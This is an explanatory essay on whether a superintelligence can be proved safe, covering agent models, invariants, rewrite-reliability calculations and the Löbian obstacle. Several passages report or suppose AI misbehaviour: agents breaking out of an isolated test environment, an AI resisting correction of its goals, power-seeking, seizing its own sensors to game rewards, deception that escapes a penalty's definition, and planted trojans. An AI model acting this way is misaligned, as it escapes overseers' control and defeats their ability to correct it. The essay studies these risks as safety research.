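# Proving the complete safety of a hypothetical superintelligence, and whether such work should dominate AI safety research

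## What does it mean to prove that a superintelligence is safe?

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one, but some AI safety researchers assume that one exists, describe it as a mathematical object, and ask what they would have to show to prove that it never does serious harm. Others would rather put most of the effort into the systems that companies run today or will run soon.

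### From a definition to a model

Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, traces the idea of superintelligence back at least to the 1960s, when I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and noted that designing machines is one of those activities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined "superintelligence" as any mind that far outperforms humans at cognitive work "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, give a more concrete definition. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it finishes perhaps ten times sooner. They point out that it would still be neither omniscient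 nor omnipotent. It could not send signals faster than light or solve the halting problem, and it would have to wait for many physical experiments to finish.

These definitions describe what the system can do but not how it would be built. This makes a proof difficult, because nobody has a design for a superintelligence to analyse, as an engineer has drawings to show that a bridge will stand. Theorists therefore work with an idealised agent instead of a real system. This agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker, often with unlimited computation. Burden dates this approach to the 2000s, when researchers took up decision theory and Bayesian probability and began to model advanced AI as a rational agent that maximises expected value.

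### The agent model

The model is a loop between an agent and its environment. In the version used in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), the agent takes an action at each time step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history, written $h_{<t}$, is the record of all steps before time $t$. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that takes any possible history and gives the next action, or a probability for each action. An environment, $\nu$, is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward.

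The value of a policy is the reward it can expect to collect from now on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $\gamma_k$ is the weight on that step, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of all the remaining weights, which keeps the value between 0 and 1. Suppose a slot machine has two levers. One pays 1 with probability 2/3, and the other pays 1 with probability 1/3. A policy that always pulls the better lever has a value of 2/3, while one that picks a lever by flipping a fair coin has a value of 1/2. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

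Decision theorists often use a utility function instead of rewards. It assigns a number to a whole history or outcome, and a discounted sum of rewards is one example. Rewards and utilities are both only the designers' measure of what they want, and an outcome can score highly and still be unsafe. One reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

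The model treats superintelligence as a matter of degree. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and much of this work relies on that definition. AIXI is at the top of that scale. It is an idealised agent that maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, and no computer can run it.

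The model's users know that it is incomplete. It treats the agent as separate from its environment, though a real robot is part of the world it acts on. It also assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues list both gaps, and they report the researcher Eric Drexler's view that a superhumanly capable system need not be a goal-driven agent and might instead be a largely automated research process made up of specialised tools.

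### The anatomy of a safety theorem

Computer scientists already have a precise notion of a safety property: a statement that some bad thing never happens. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, write the safety of a program $P$ as

$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) := \forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

where $x$ is an input, $s$ is a number of steps, and $\mathsf{Viol}$ holds if running $P$ on $x$ for $s$ steps violates the specification, which is a precise statement of the behaviour that the proof should establish. In words, no input ever leads to a violation, however long the program runs. A single bad run refutes this. A list of good runs does not establish it unless the list is complete, and for real systems it never is. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment that the company had tested and validated. They did it by chaining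 vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

A finite proof can still cover infinitely many runs. The usual method is to find an invariant, which is a property of the program's state that holds at the start, is preserved by every step, and rules out a violation. For example, suppose a warehouse robot must never cross a painted line. It starts five metres away, and at each step its controller lets it move at most one metre, and only if at least two metres remain. The invariant is that at least one metre remains. This is true at the start, and every step preserves it, because a move from two metres or more leaves at least one metre, and a robot nearer than two metres stays where it is. This proves, without simulating any runs, that the robot never crosses the line, whatever commands it receives and however long it operates.

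Now suppose that the floor is wet and the wheels slide. The robot may cross the line, and the theorem is still true, because it concerns a robot that moves at most one metre per step. Kang and Kim list four conditions on which every such guarantee depends and which the proof itself does not establish:

- The program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs.
- The mathematical theory in which the proof takes place is consistent.
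- The formal definition of safety captures what people mean by safety.
- The model matches the system that someone actually deploys.

The wet floor violates the last of these conditions. For AI systems, whether that condition holds depends largely on the world model, the formal description of the environment in which the system acts.

A theorem about an idealised agent has the same structure as a proof about a program, but more premises. The program becomes a policy, and the inputs become everything the environment might do. The premises might be that the environment belongs to a certain class, that the agent maximises a certain quantity, and that its initial beliefs assign the truth a nonzero probability. The conclusion might be that no history reaches a catastrophic state, or that the agent is corrigible, meaning that it is ready to let its operators correct it or shut it down. The theorem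 guarantees "complete" safety only when its premises hold.

Some premises of a safety proof are value judgements, which have to come from outside the mathematics. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second goal. The AI is kept in a deliberately weak software enclosure, so that any dangerous ability would also let it get out and reach an off switch. Nobody can prove in general that adding this goal to other safety measures never makes matters worse, because an AI that escaped human control might happen to turn out well for humanity, and the shutdown goal would have prevented that. The proof needs the premise that people want any AI with uncomfortable levels of capability to be off, whatever good it might have done. Most people would probably accept this premise.

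Advocates of proof have been open about these limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which long concentrated on the mathematical foundations of advanced AI, described them in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), using examples mainly from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme was as hard as factoring large numbers. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break it much more easily by tricking a user into decrypting a chosen message, an attack that the formal requirements had not covered. MIRI concluded that a proof gives more confidence than is otherwise possible, but never certainty, and its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". However, according to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, most advocates of guaranteed-safety approaches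 believe that strong proofs can effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero for complex AI software in the physical world.

### Three meanings of "in the limit"

Research on superintelligence often reasons "in the limit", a phrase that covers three idealisations which are easy to run together.

Theorists sometimes assume an agent with unlimited capability, which has the best policy no matter how much computation it would take to find. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, summarise a theorem that, under weak assumptions, optimal policies in finite decision problems tend to seek power. Yudkowsky, in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, bases a design rule on the same idealisation, that an advanced AI should stay safe, or fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome.

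An asymptotic guarantee is a theorem about what holds eventually, often with no limit on how long that takes. For example, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that in every computable environment, the gap between the value of an agent named Inq and the best achievable value shrinks to zero with probability 1.

A worst-case guarantee holds for every environment or adversary in a stated class. For example, a certified robustness proof shows that altering an image by less than a given amount will not change a classifier's answer.

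A result in one of these senses need not hold in another. For example, unlimited capability does not ensure long-run success. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI, despite its unlimited computation, does not approach the best achievable value in every computable environment, because it explores too little to overcome its initial beliefs. If those beliefs predict disaster after any departure from some arbitrary routine, the agent keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than a minimal reward from doing so, and it never gathers the evidence that would correct them.

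Long-run success does not ensure safety along the way, either. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent like Inq has to keep trying everything, since in some computable environment the option it neglects is the one that yields high reward. If the true environment offers no way to earn near-maximal reward forever, as they assume, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or so confined that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The optimality guarantee still holds, because it compares the agent with the best policy available from its present position, and in an inescapable trap every policy does equally badly. The theorem covers other events too, and one of these could be the event that the agent's operators most want to avoid.

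A worst-case guarantee covers only the class of cases it was proved for. The image certificate no longer holds if an attacker makes a larger alteration or breaks into the server instead. A guarantee can also be both worst-case and asymptotic. Inq's guarantee is worst-case because it covers every computable environment, but it is asymptotic within each one, so it gives no date by which the agent will perform well.

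### Idealised agents and microcosms

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence. Researchers can study the theoretical limit of intelligence, which gives an upper bound, or they can extrapolate up from today's systems, at the risk that superintelligence turns out very different. The theory of the upper limit is well understood but far from practice. They compare this theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build a modern engine.

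Empirical safety work tests and improves the safety of existing systems. It typically studies what Hendrycks and Mazeika call microcosms, which are simpler problems in current systems that share important features with expected future problems. One of their examples is the trojan, a hidden behaviour planted in a neural network and set off by a particular trigger. It resembles, on a small scale, an advanced AI that behaves well until it has the chance to do otherwise. Because researchers can plant the trojan themselves, they can check whether a detection method has found it. In the work Hendrycks and Mazeika describe, researchers could remove the bad behaviour even when the trigger they recovered did not match the original. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that this lesson may not transfer if hidden behaviour in advanced AI looks very different from today's trojans.

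The two kinds of work also have different targets. According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, the question in abstract research is "how can this safety mechanism make strong AI completely safe?", while the question in empirical research is how to steer development in a safer direction. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure progress in "nines" of reliability. A system that succeeds with probability $p$ has $-\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine cuts the chance of failure tenfold. Complete safety would require $p = 1$, which no finite number of nines reaches.

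Hendrycks and Mazeika use "empirical" broadly and explicitly include research with proofs, such as certified robustness, so this is not a dispute between mathematicians and experimenters. Certifying an image classifier may require mathematics as difficult as proving a theorem about an idealised agent, but anyone can run the classifier, attack it and find out whether the premises of the proof were true.

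Researchers disagree about how much of AI safety research should start from a hypothetical superintelligence and aim at proof, and how much should start from existing systems. The answer depends on whether an idealised agent or a present-day model is the better guide to a system that nobody has yet seen. Those who favour starting from the superintelligence do not want an AI's safety to depend on guesses about what it will be unable to know or do. Those who favour starting from existing systems, such as Hendrycks and Mazeika, accept that abstract work can clarify goals and reveal possible failures, but expect progress to come mainly from testing. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) suggests that if future systems are scaled-up versions of current ones, a safety method that shows no sign of working now is unlikely to work later.

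## Why aim for proof instead of steady improvement?

Engineers make most technologies safer by using them, finding out how they fail, and fixing the faults. For this to work, people have to survive each failure, notice it, and still be able to change the system. Researchers who aim for proof doubt that these conditions would hold with a superintelligence.

### Failures that nobody can correct

Computer chips pose a mild version of the problem. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, notes that a chip might have 155 million transistors and that its maker cannot patch it once it is built. Engineers therefore prove such a design correct in advance. If a chip still turns out to be faulty, its maker can recall it, but people might be unable to recall a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

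MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives a recent version of this argument. Developers normally get AI systems to work by learning from many failures. With superintelligence, MIRI expects that they would have to solve many problems on the "first critical try", partly because those problems do not show up in weaker systems. Even if everyone survived a failure and understood it, developers might be unable to fix the AI. An AI pursuing a goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal, because they would make the original goal less likely to be achieved.

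This is a good reason to want high confidence before switching such a system on, but it does not show that the confidence must come from proof. It could equally be a reason not to build the system, and MIRI now calls on governments to halt development.

Yudkowsky's chapter also explains why someone might plan for a sudden jump in capability without being sure that one will happen. A plan designed for slow progress could fail catastrophically if capability jumped, while a plan designed for a jump should still leave people better off if progress turned out to be slow. Everitt and colleagues make a similar argument, comparing such planning to constructing earthquake-safe buildings in cities where earthquakes are unlikely. The comparison works as long as the precaution leaves enough money to protect against other dangers, such as fires.

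### Ten thousand rewrites

The argument for proof that is easiest to quantify concerns an AI that rewrites itself. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues cite I. J. Good's point that a machine that had made itself smarter would find still more improvements. It might rewrite itself thousands of times, and any rewrite could damage its goals.

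The main danger here is that an AI with good goals could make a mistake while editing its own code. It would have a reason to keep those goals. Everitt and colleagues list goal preservation among the aims that agents with very different final goals would tend to share. Yudkowsky compares the situation to a pill that would make him enjoy murder, which he would not knowingly take because he does not want people to die.

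Suppose that each rewrite preserves safe goals with probability 0.999, that failures are independent, and that nothing repairs a failure once it has happened. The probability that safe goals survive 10,000 rewrites is then

$$0.999^{10{,}000} = e^{10{,}000\,\ln 0.999} \approx e^{-10.005} \approx 0.00005$$

The chance of survival drops below one half after 693 rewrites. For the AI to have a 99% chance of getting through all 10,000, its failure rate could be at most about one in a million per rewrite. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low. Supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take about three million independent trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the real rewrites.

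Proof appeals to people who take this calculation seriously because a proof's reliability does not fall with length in the same way. Yudkowsky writes that a formal proof of ten billion steps is just as reliable as one of ten steps. In a 2005 message that MIRI quotes, he had said more carefully that the axioms might be inconsistent, but that if they are consistent, a longer proof adds no independent sources of failure. An AI that proved each rewrite safe before adopting it would therefore rely on the same few premises every time, such as the axioms, the proof checker and the specification. If the probability that all these premises hold is 0.9, and nothing else can go wrong, the probability that all 10,000 rewrites succeed is at least 0.9. That figure is lower than the 0.999 for a single rewrite without proof, but far higher than the 0.00005 for the whole series.

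The drawback is that a false premise can now spoil every rewrite at once. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* acknowledges this in a list of ways to wipe out the human species that would be easier than building a Friendly AI, his term for an AI with deliberately chosen, beneficial motivations. One is to master self-improvement that preserves a goal with near certainty, without understanding how to choose the right goal. An agent also faces a logical difficulty, connected with Löb's theorem, in proving that it can trust a successor that reasons as it does.

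The independence assumption does much of the work in the calculation. In general, the probability that every rewrite succeeds is a product:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ succeed}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{rewrite } k \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier ones succeeded})$$

If the rewrites are independent, every factor stays at 0.999, so 5,000 successes in a row are no evidence that the next rewrite will go well. But suppose the AI uses one method for all its rewrites, and the method is either sound or broken. If it is sound with probability 0.999, the whole series succeeds with probability at least 0.999, because the failures all occur together. If we know only that each rewrite, taken on its own, has a failure rate of 0.001, the chance that all 10,000 succeed could be anything from 0 to 0.999.

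Failures might also become rarer with each rewrite. If the first rewrite fails with probability 0.001 and the risk halves each time, the risks add up to less than 0.002, however many rewrites follow. A more capable AI might well check its work better, but it might also attempt larger and stranger rewrites, so it is hard to say whether the risk would rise or fall.

Error correction changes the result even if failures stay independent and equally frequent. Suppose a reviewer inspects each rewrite before it takes effect and undoes some of the bad ones. The reviewer could be the previous version of the AI, a separate program or a team of people.

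| Bad rewrites caught | Remaining failure rate per rewrite | Chance that safe goals survive 10,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 |

A reviewer who misses one bad rewrite in a hundred raises the chance of success from almost zero to 90%, without proving anything. But timing matters, because a rewrite with bad goals, once in control, has a reason to resist correction, as MIRI describes, and may do irreversible harm before anyone acts. The table also assumes that the reviewer's misses are random. A reviewer with a blind spot would miss the same kind of mistake every time.

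Multiplying probabilities can also make catastrophe look less likely. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists six conditions that must all hold before a self-improving AI causes a catastrophe, including that containment fails, that human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail, and that nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones. The paper does not assign probabilities, but if each condition had an independent probability of one half, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 64. However, an AI that could break out of containment would probably also be harder to deter, so independence is as doubtful here as it is for the rewrites.

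The calculation shows that a failure rate that looks excellent for one step can be far too high over a long series of steps without correction, but it doesn't show that only proof can help. It also assumes that superintelligence would arrive through thousands of self-directed rewrites rather than through new models that people train and test one at a time.

### A system that searches for gaps

Ordinary testing covers the situations that testers think of, but a powerful search process may find others. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda by two MIRI researchers, describes a genetic algorithm whose task was to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It was searching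 for anything that scored well, and its designers had not thought of radios. Soares and Fallenstein expect a superintelligence to find far less obvious strategies, and they conclude that even extensive testing, combined with a gut feeling that the system will continue to behave, is not enough.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to surpass the best humans in many areas, and they want designs that stay safe even against malicious AGIs. They think such an AGI will very likely find and exploit vulnerabilities in any system that has no proof of safety. They favor proof because no AGI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

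Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, yet a program of only 300 lines can check proofs in the formal language Metamath. People could therefore write a specification and have an AI produce a program together with a proof that the program meets it. They would need to trust the checker but not the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro want computer hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof, and DNA synthesis machines and drones that work on the same principle. They expect that the programs that pass will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify.

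Much of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal consists of barriers that hold regardless of what the AI inside them is trying to do. The MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein would rather build an agent that has no incentive to get past a barrier. They point out that simply penalising deception gives the agent a reason to find behaviour that deceives people but falls outside the technical definition. In his chapter, Yudkowsky likewise warns that no system is secure if it is searching for ways to defeat its own security.

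The oscillator also shows a limit of proof. Soares and Fallenstein observe that the algorithm would not have found the radio on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A proof about that simulated board would not have covered the radio, just as the proof about the warehouse robot did not cover the wet floor. The prospect of a clever adversary is therefore a reason to prefer proof to testing only if the world model includes whatever the adversary could exploit.

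### Knowing what to build

Soares and Fallenstein also had a practical reason for starting with theory, since there was no smarter-than-human system to test. They chose problems they thought almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, and expected solutions to be useful whether such systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

Aiming for proof is a bet that the same problems will remain as the technology changes. Yudkowsky writes that any two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia. If so, what researchers learn about one design may not apply to the next, but it is also less clear that one theory could cover them all. The case for the agenda is that different designs can still face the same problem. For example, if designers score an agent by the rewards it observes, a very capable agent might take control of its own sensors instead of doing what the rewards were meant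 to encourage. This problem follows from the scoring rule, whether or not the agent is a neural network, but it arises only if the system pursues a high score.

Researchers may also need theory to specify what a successful system would do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no particular chess move has to follow from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, but the description clarified what a practical chess program was approximating.

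They want a similar description for AI, and they divide the work into two parts. Researchers can already study exactly what problem the system should solve, but they will need a real system before they can explain why it solves that problem. Even simple goals are hard to specify. Suppose an agent's goal is to produce as much diamond as possible, and its designers have defined diamond as a particular arrangement of atoms. If the agent starts to model the world using quantum physics, it needs a way to find the atoms in its new model before it can count any diamond.

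MIRI's best-known defence of this approach is an analogy with rocketry. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* compares MIRI's research to asking how to fire a cannonball into a stable orbit around a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. A later fictional dialogue develops the idea in a world that has aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics. A sceptic suggests pointing a craft at the Moon and steering along the way, and a researcher replies that nobody can yet describe a path to the Moon even for a simplified rocket. She thinks the present chance of success is close to zero and that understanding the simple case is how to raise it, though she does not expect anyone to travel by cannon and does not think a theorem would guarantee a landing.

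The analogy explains well why unrealistic models can be useful. It is weaker as evidence that AI needs this kind of theory now, because it assumes that AI has an undiscovered equivalent of Newtonian mechanics. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* agrees that Newtonian mechanics would help with a first trip to the Moon, but adds that it would not be enough, since engineers had many other problems to solve. The people who reached the Moon had experience from many failed rockets as well as the theory.

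Soares and Fallenstein claim that certain theoretical insights ought to come before practice where mistakes can kill people. They acknowledge that practice has often preceded theory, and that people might build a superintelligence from methods they barely understand.

### How complete is "complete safety"?

Advocates of proof have not all promised the same thing. In the 2013 post that disclaimed certainty, Luke Muehlhauser, writing for MIRI, acknowledged that Yudkowsky had used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008. He suggested that Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, which would increase confidence in the system, rather than proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. MIRI also did not expect to verify a whole AI, and Muehlhauser mentioned the possibility of making only the top layer of control simple enough for proofs.

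MIRI also expected the specification to be harder to get right than in computer security, because defining "friendly" involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. The proof could also be wrong. In 2007 cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof, and two years later others showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof contained an error that nobody had noticed. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* argues more generally that the unreliability of proofs limits how confident anyone can be in conclusions based on them. Checking proofs by computer removes much of this risk.

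Soares and Fallenstein call mistakes in early AI systems inevitable, and devote part of their agenda to agents that would help their programmers correct them. They leave out program verification because many others were already working on it. Their agenda therefore contains no plan to prove that a finished system is completely safe.

"Complete safety" describes Tegmark and Omohundro's position better. They call proof the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. Read narrowly, this is almost true by definition, since testing can't guarantee safety. The more important claim is that a system without a guarantee will probably fail. Whether that is true depends on how good an adversary would be at finding the system's flaws.

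For MIRI, "complete safety" describes the standard a design had to meet better than the result anyone expected. Its 2013 post sums up the position by saying that an AI its builders have proved correct "might work", while one they have not proved correct "definitely won't work". The second claim is extremely strong, and the post gives no separate argument for it, yet the case against steady improvement depends largely on it. If every unproved superintelligence is certain to fail, making one slightly more reliable achieves nothing, but if some would turn out fine, each gain in reliability is worth having.

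## Can an agent prove that its successors will be safe?

An AI that proves each rewrite of itself safe before adopting it has to prove something about the rewritten AI's future decisions, including decisions about further rewrites. The rewritten AI should also be smarter than the AI that writes the proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that the simplest version of this plan fails for purely logical reasons, whatever "safe" means. Much of MIRI's early mathematical work was an attempt to get around this problem.

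### Trust without prediction

The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. The online article *Vingean reflection* points out that they still had good reason to believe it would play to win, because they knew how it searched the tree of possible moves. MIRI wanted to know how an AI could have the same kind of confidence in a smarter version of itself.

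The Vingean principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is that an agent cannot work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an AI general running a whole war. Existing verification methods could show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but the general has far more freedom to devise strategies nobody expected. Anyone who wants to trust the general has to reason about how it makes decisions.

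The usual model of a rational agent is little help here because it values an action by first working out the best choice at every later point, which the Vingean principle rules out. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces Fallenstein and Soares's paper *Vingean Reflection*, explains that researchers instead studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

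### An agent that acts only on proof

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component, the suggester, which nobody fully trusts. After each observation the suggester may propose an action, but it must supply a proof, in a formal theory $T$, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback action. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise falls back. As long as everything that $T$ proves is true, the agent never does worse in expectation than its fallback. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a very similar design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility.

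Now suppose the proposed action is to replace the agent with a new one of the same design, which has a better suggester and uses a theory $T'$. To approve the replacement, the first agent needs an argument like this:

1. The new agent will always take either its fallback action or an action that $T'$ proves to be at least as good. The first agent can establish this by reading the new agent's code.
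2. Whatever $T'$ proves is true.
3. So the new agent will always do at least as well as its own fallback policy.
4. Switching to the new fallback policy is at least as good as the old fallback action, so the replacement is acceptable.

The people who build the first agent rely on much the same argument, and they simply believe that its theory proves only true things. The agent itself can use only what $T$ proves, so it needs a proof of step 2. If $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ stands for "$T'$ proves $\varphi$", it needs

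$$T \vdash \Box_{T'}\varphi \to \varphi$$

for every statement $\varphi$ about how good one of the new agent's actions is. The natural choice would be for the new agent to keep the old theory, so that $T' = T$. Löb's theorem shows why this does not work.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a theory can prove "if this theory proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", it can already prove $\varphi$. In symbols, for a formal theory $T$ that includes basic arithmetic:

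$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

A theory can therefore vouch for its own proofs of a statement only if it proves that statement anyway.

The argument uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself. $T$ proves that $\psi$ is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$", and a standard construction in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists. Assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, leaving out the subscript $T$. Then:

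1. $T$ proves $\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, by the choice of $\psi$.
2. $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$. This is because $T$ can prove that step 1 is provable, and that if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
3. $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, because $T$ can prove that it is able to confirm any of its own proofs.
4. $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$, from steps 2 and 3.
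5. $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, from step 4 and the assumption.
6. $T$ proves $\psi$, because $\psi$ is equivalent to the statement in step 5.
7. $T$ proves $\Box\psi$, because it has just proved $\psi$.
8. $T$ proves $\varphi$, from steps 5 and 7.

If $T$ could prove, for every statement, that a proof in $T$ implies the statement is true, it would prove every statement, including $0 = 1$. Restricting this to statements of the form "this action is at least as good as the fallback" doesn't help, because $T$ would then prove that statement for every possible action. As Fallenstein and Soares observe, $T$ would then prove that the fallback is the worst of all policies, and the agent would approve any action.

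The agent could instead use a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. But if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove that everything it proves is true, so step 2 is missing and the agent cannot approve a successor of its own design, even an obviously harmless one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle. It applies even to an agent that leaves its code alone, because its future self is its successor. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI workshop, describes an "AI suicide problem" in which most logical agents with a strict safety requirement want to destroy themselves because they cannot prove that they will be safe in future.

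The obstacle also arises outside set theory, because Löb's argument needs only a self-referential sentence and the three facts about provability used in steps 2, 3 and 7. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief meet the same conditions and become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. These include S4 and S5, which assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and KD45, which makes the weaker assumption that an agent never believes a contradiction. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

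### A chain that runs out

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Löb's theorem stops a theory from vouching for itself, but a stronger theory can vouch for a weaker one. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and build each later theory by adding trust in the one before:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \left\{\Box_{T_n}\varphi \to \varphi \;\text{ for every } \varphi\right\}$$

If the first agent uses $T_3$, the chain looks like this:

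| Agent | Theory it uses | Strongest theory it can trust in a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First | $T_3$ | $T_2$ |
| Second | $T_2$ | $T_1$ |
| Third | $T_1$ | $T_0$ |
| Fourth | $T_0$ | None in the sequence |

After three rewrites, the AI can no longer use the argument. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of starting from $T_7$, which allows seven rewrites, and do not find this "particularly satisfactory". An AI that rewrites itself 10,000 times would have to start from at least $T_{10{,}000}$, so its designers would need to fix a limit in advance. The AI would also lose some logical strength with each rewrite. $T_1$ can prove that ZFC is consistent but $T_0$ cannot, so a successor that ought to be smarter than its parent could prove less. Logicians can extend the sequence beyond all the finite numbers by labelling theories with infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals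 is finite, so the number of trusted rewrites is still finite.

### Putting things off forever

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that "tile", meaning each approves a successor with essentially the same decision criterion, so the pattern can repeat indefinitely. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions from their paper. In both, each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level set at the start.

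In one workaround, Marcello's waterfall, each agent uses a slightly different theory, which lets it trust the next theory in an endless sequence. No theory has to prove its own soundness, so the agents get past the Löbian obstacle, but they run into what MIRI researchers call the procrastination paradox.

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent sees no harm in waiting. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses plain ZFC presses it at once, because it cannot trust its successor enough to wait. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as partly a protection, and any good way around it must not bring the paradox back.

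The other construction, model polymorphism (originally called parametric polymorphism), avoids both problems. The agent's theory contains a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified number of steps, and the agent must prove that nothing goes wrong for $\kappa$ steps. If its successor proves the same claim, the agent concludes that nothing goes wrong for $\kappa - 1$ steps. This is enough because the agent has checked the present step itself. People outside the system, who believe that the reasoning holds for every value of $\kappa$, can conclude that the agents stay safe indefinitely.

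Fallenstein and Soares describe another partial solution, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can prove that the next is reliable about statements of the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$", where a computer can check $\psi(\ell)$ for any particular $\ell$. In a computable world, safety properties such as "at no time $\ell$ has the AI destroyed the world" can have this form. "Someone eventually presses the button" does not, so the agent cannot use the next theory's proof of it as a reason to wait. The result also covers agents that maximise discounted reward, because the total weight of all rewards after a given date is known and shrinks towards zero as the date gets later.

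These solutions are stranger than they first look. *Open Problems* describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook because its memory is nearly full, and reads the note a week later. The agent knows that it must have proved the theorem, but because of Löb's theorem it cannot conclude that what it proved is true.

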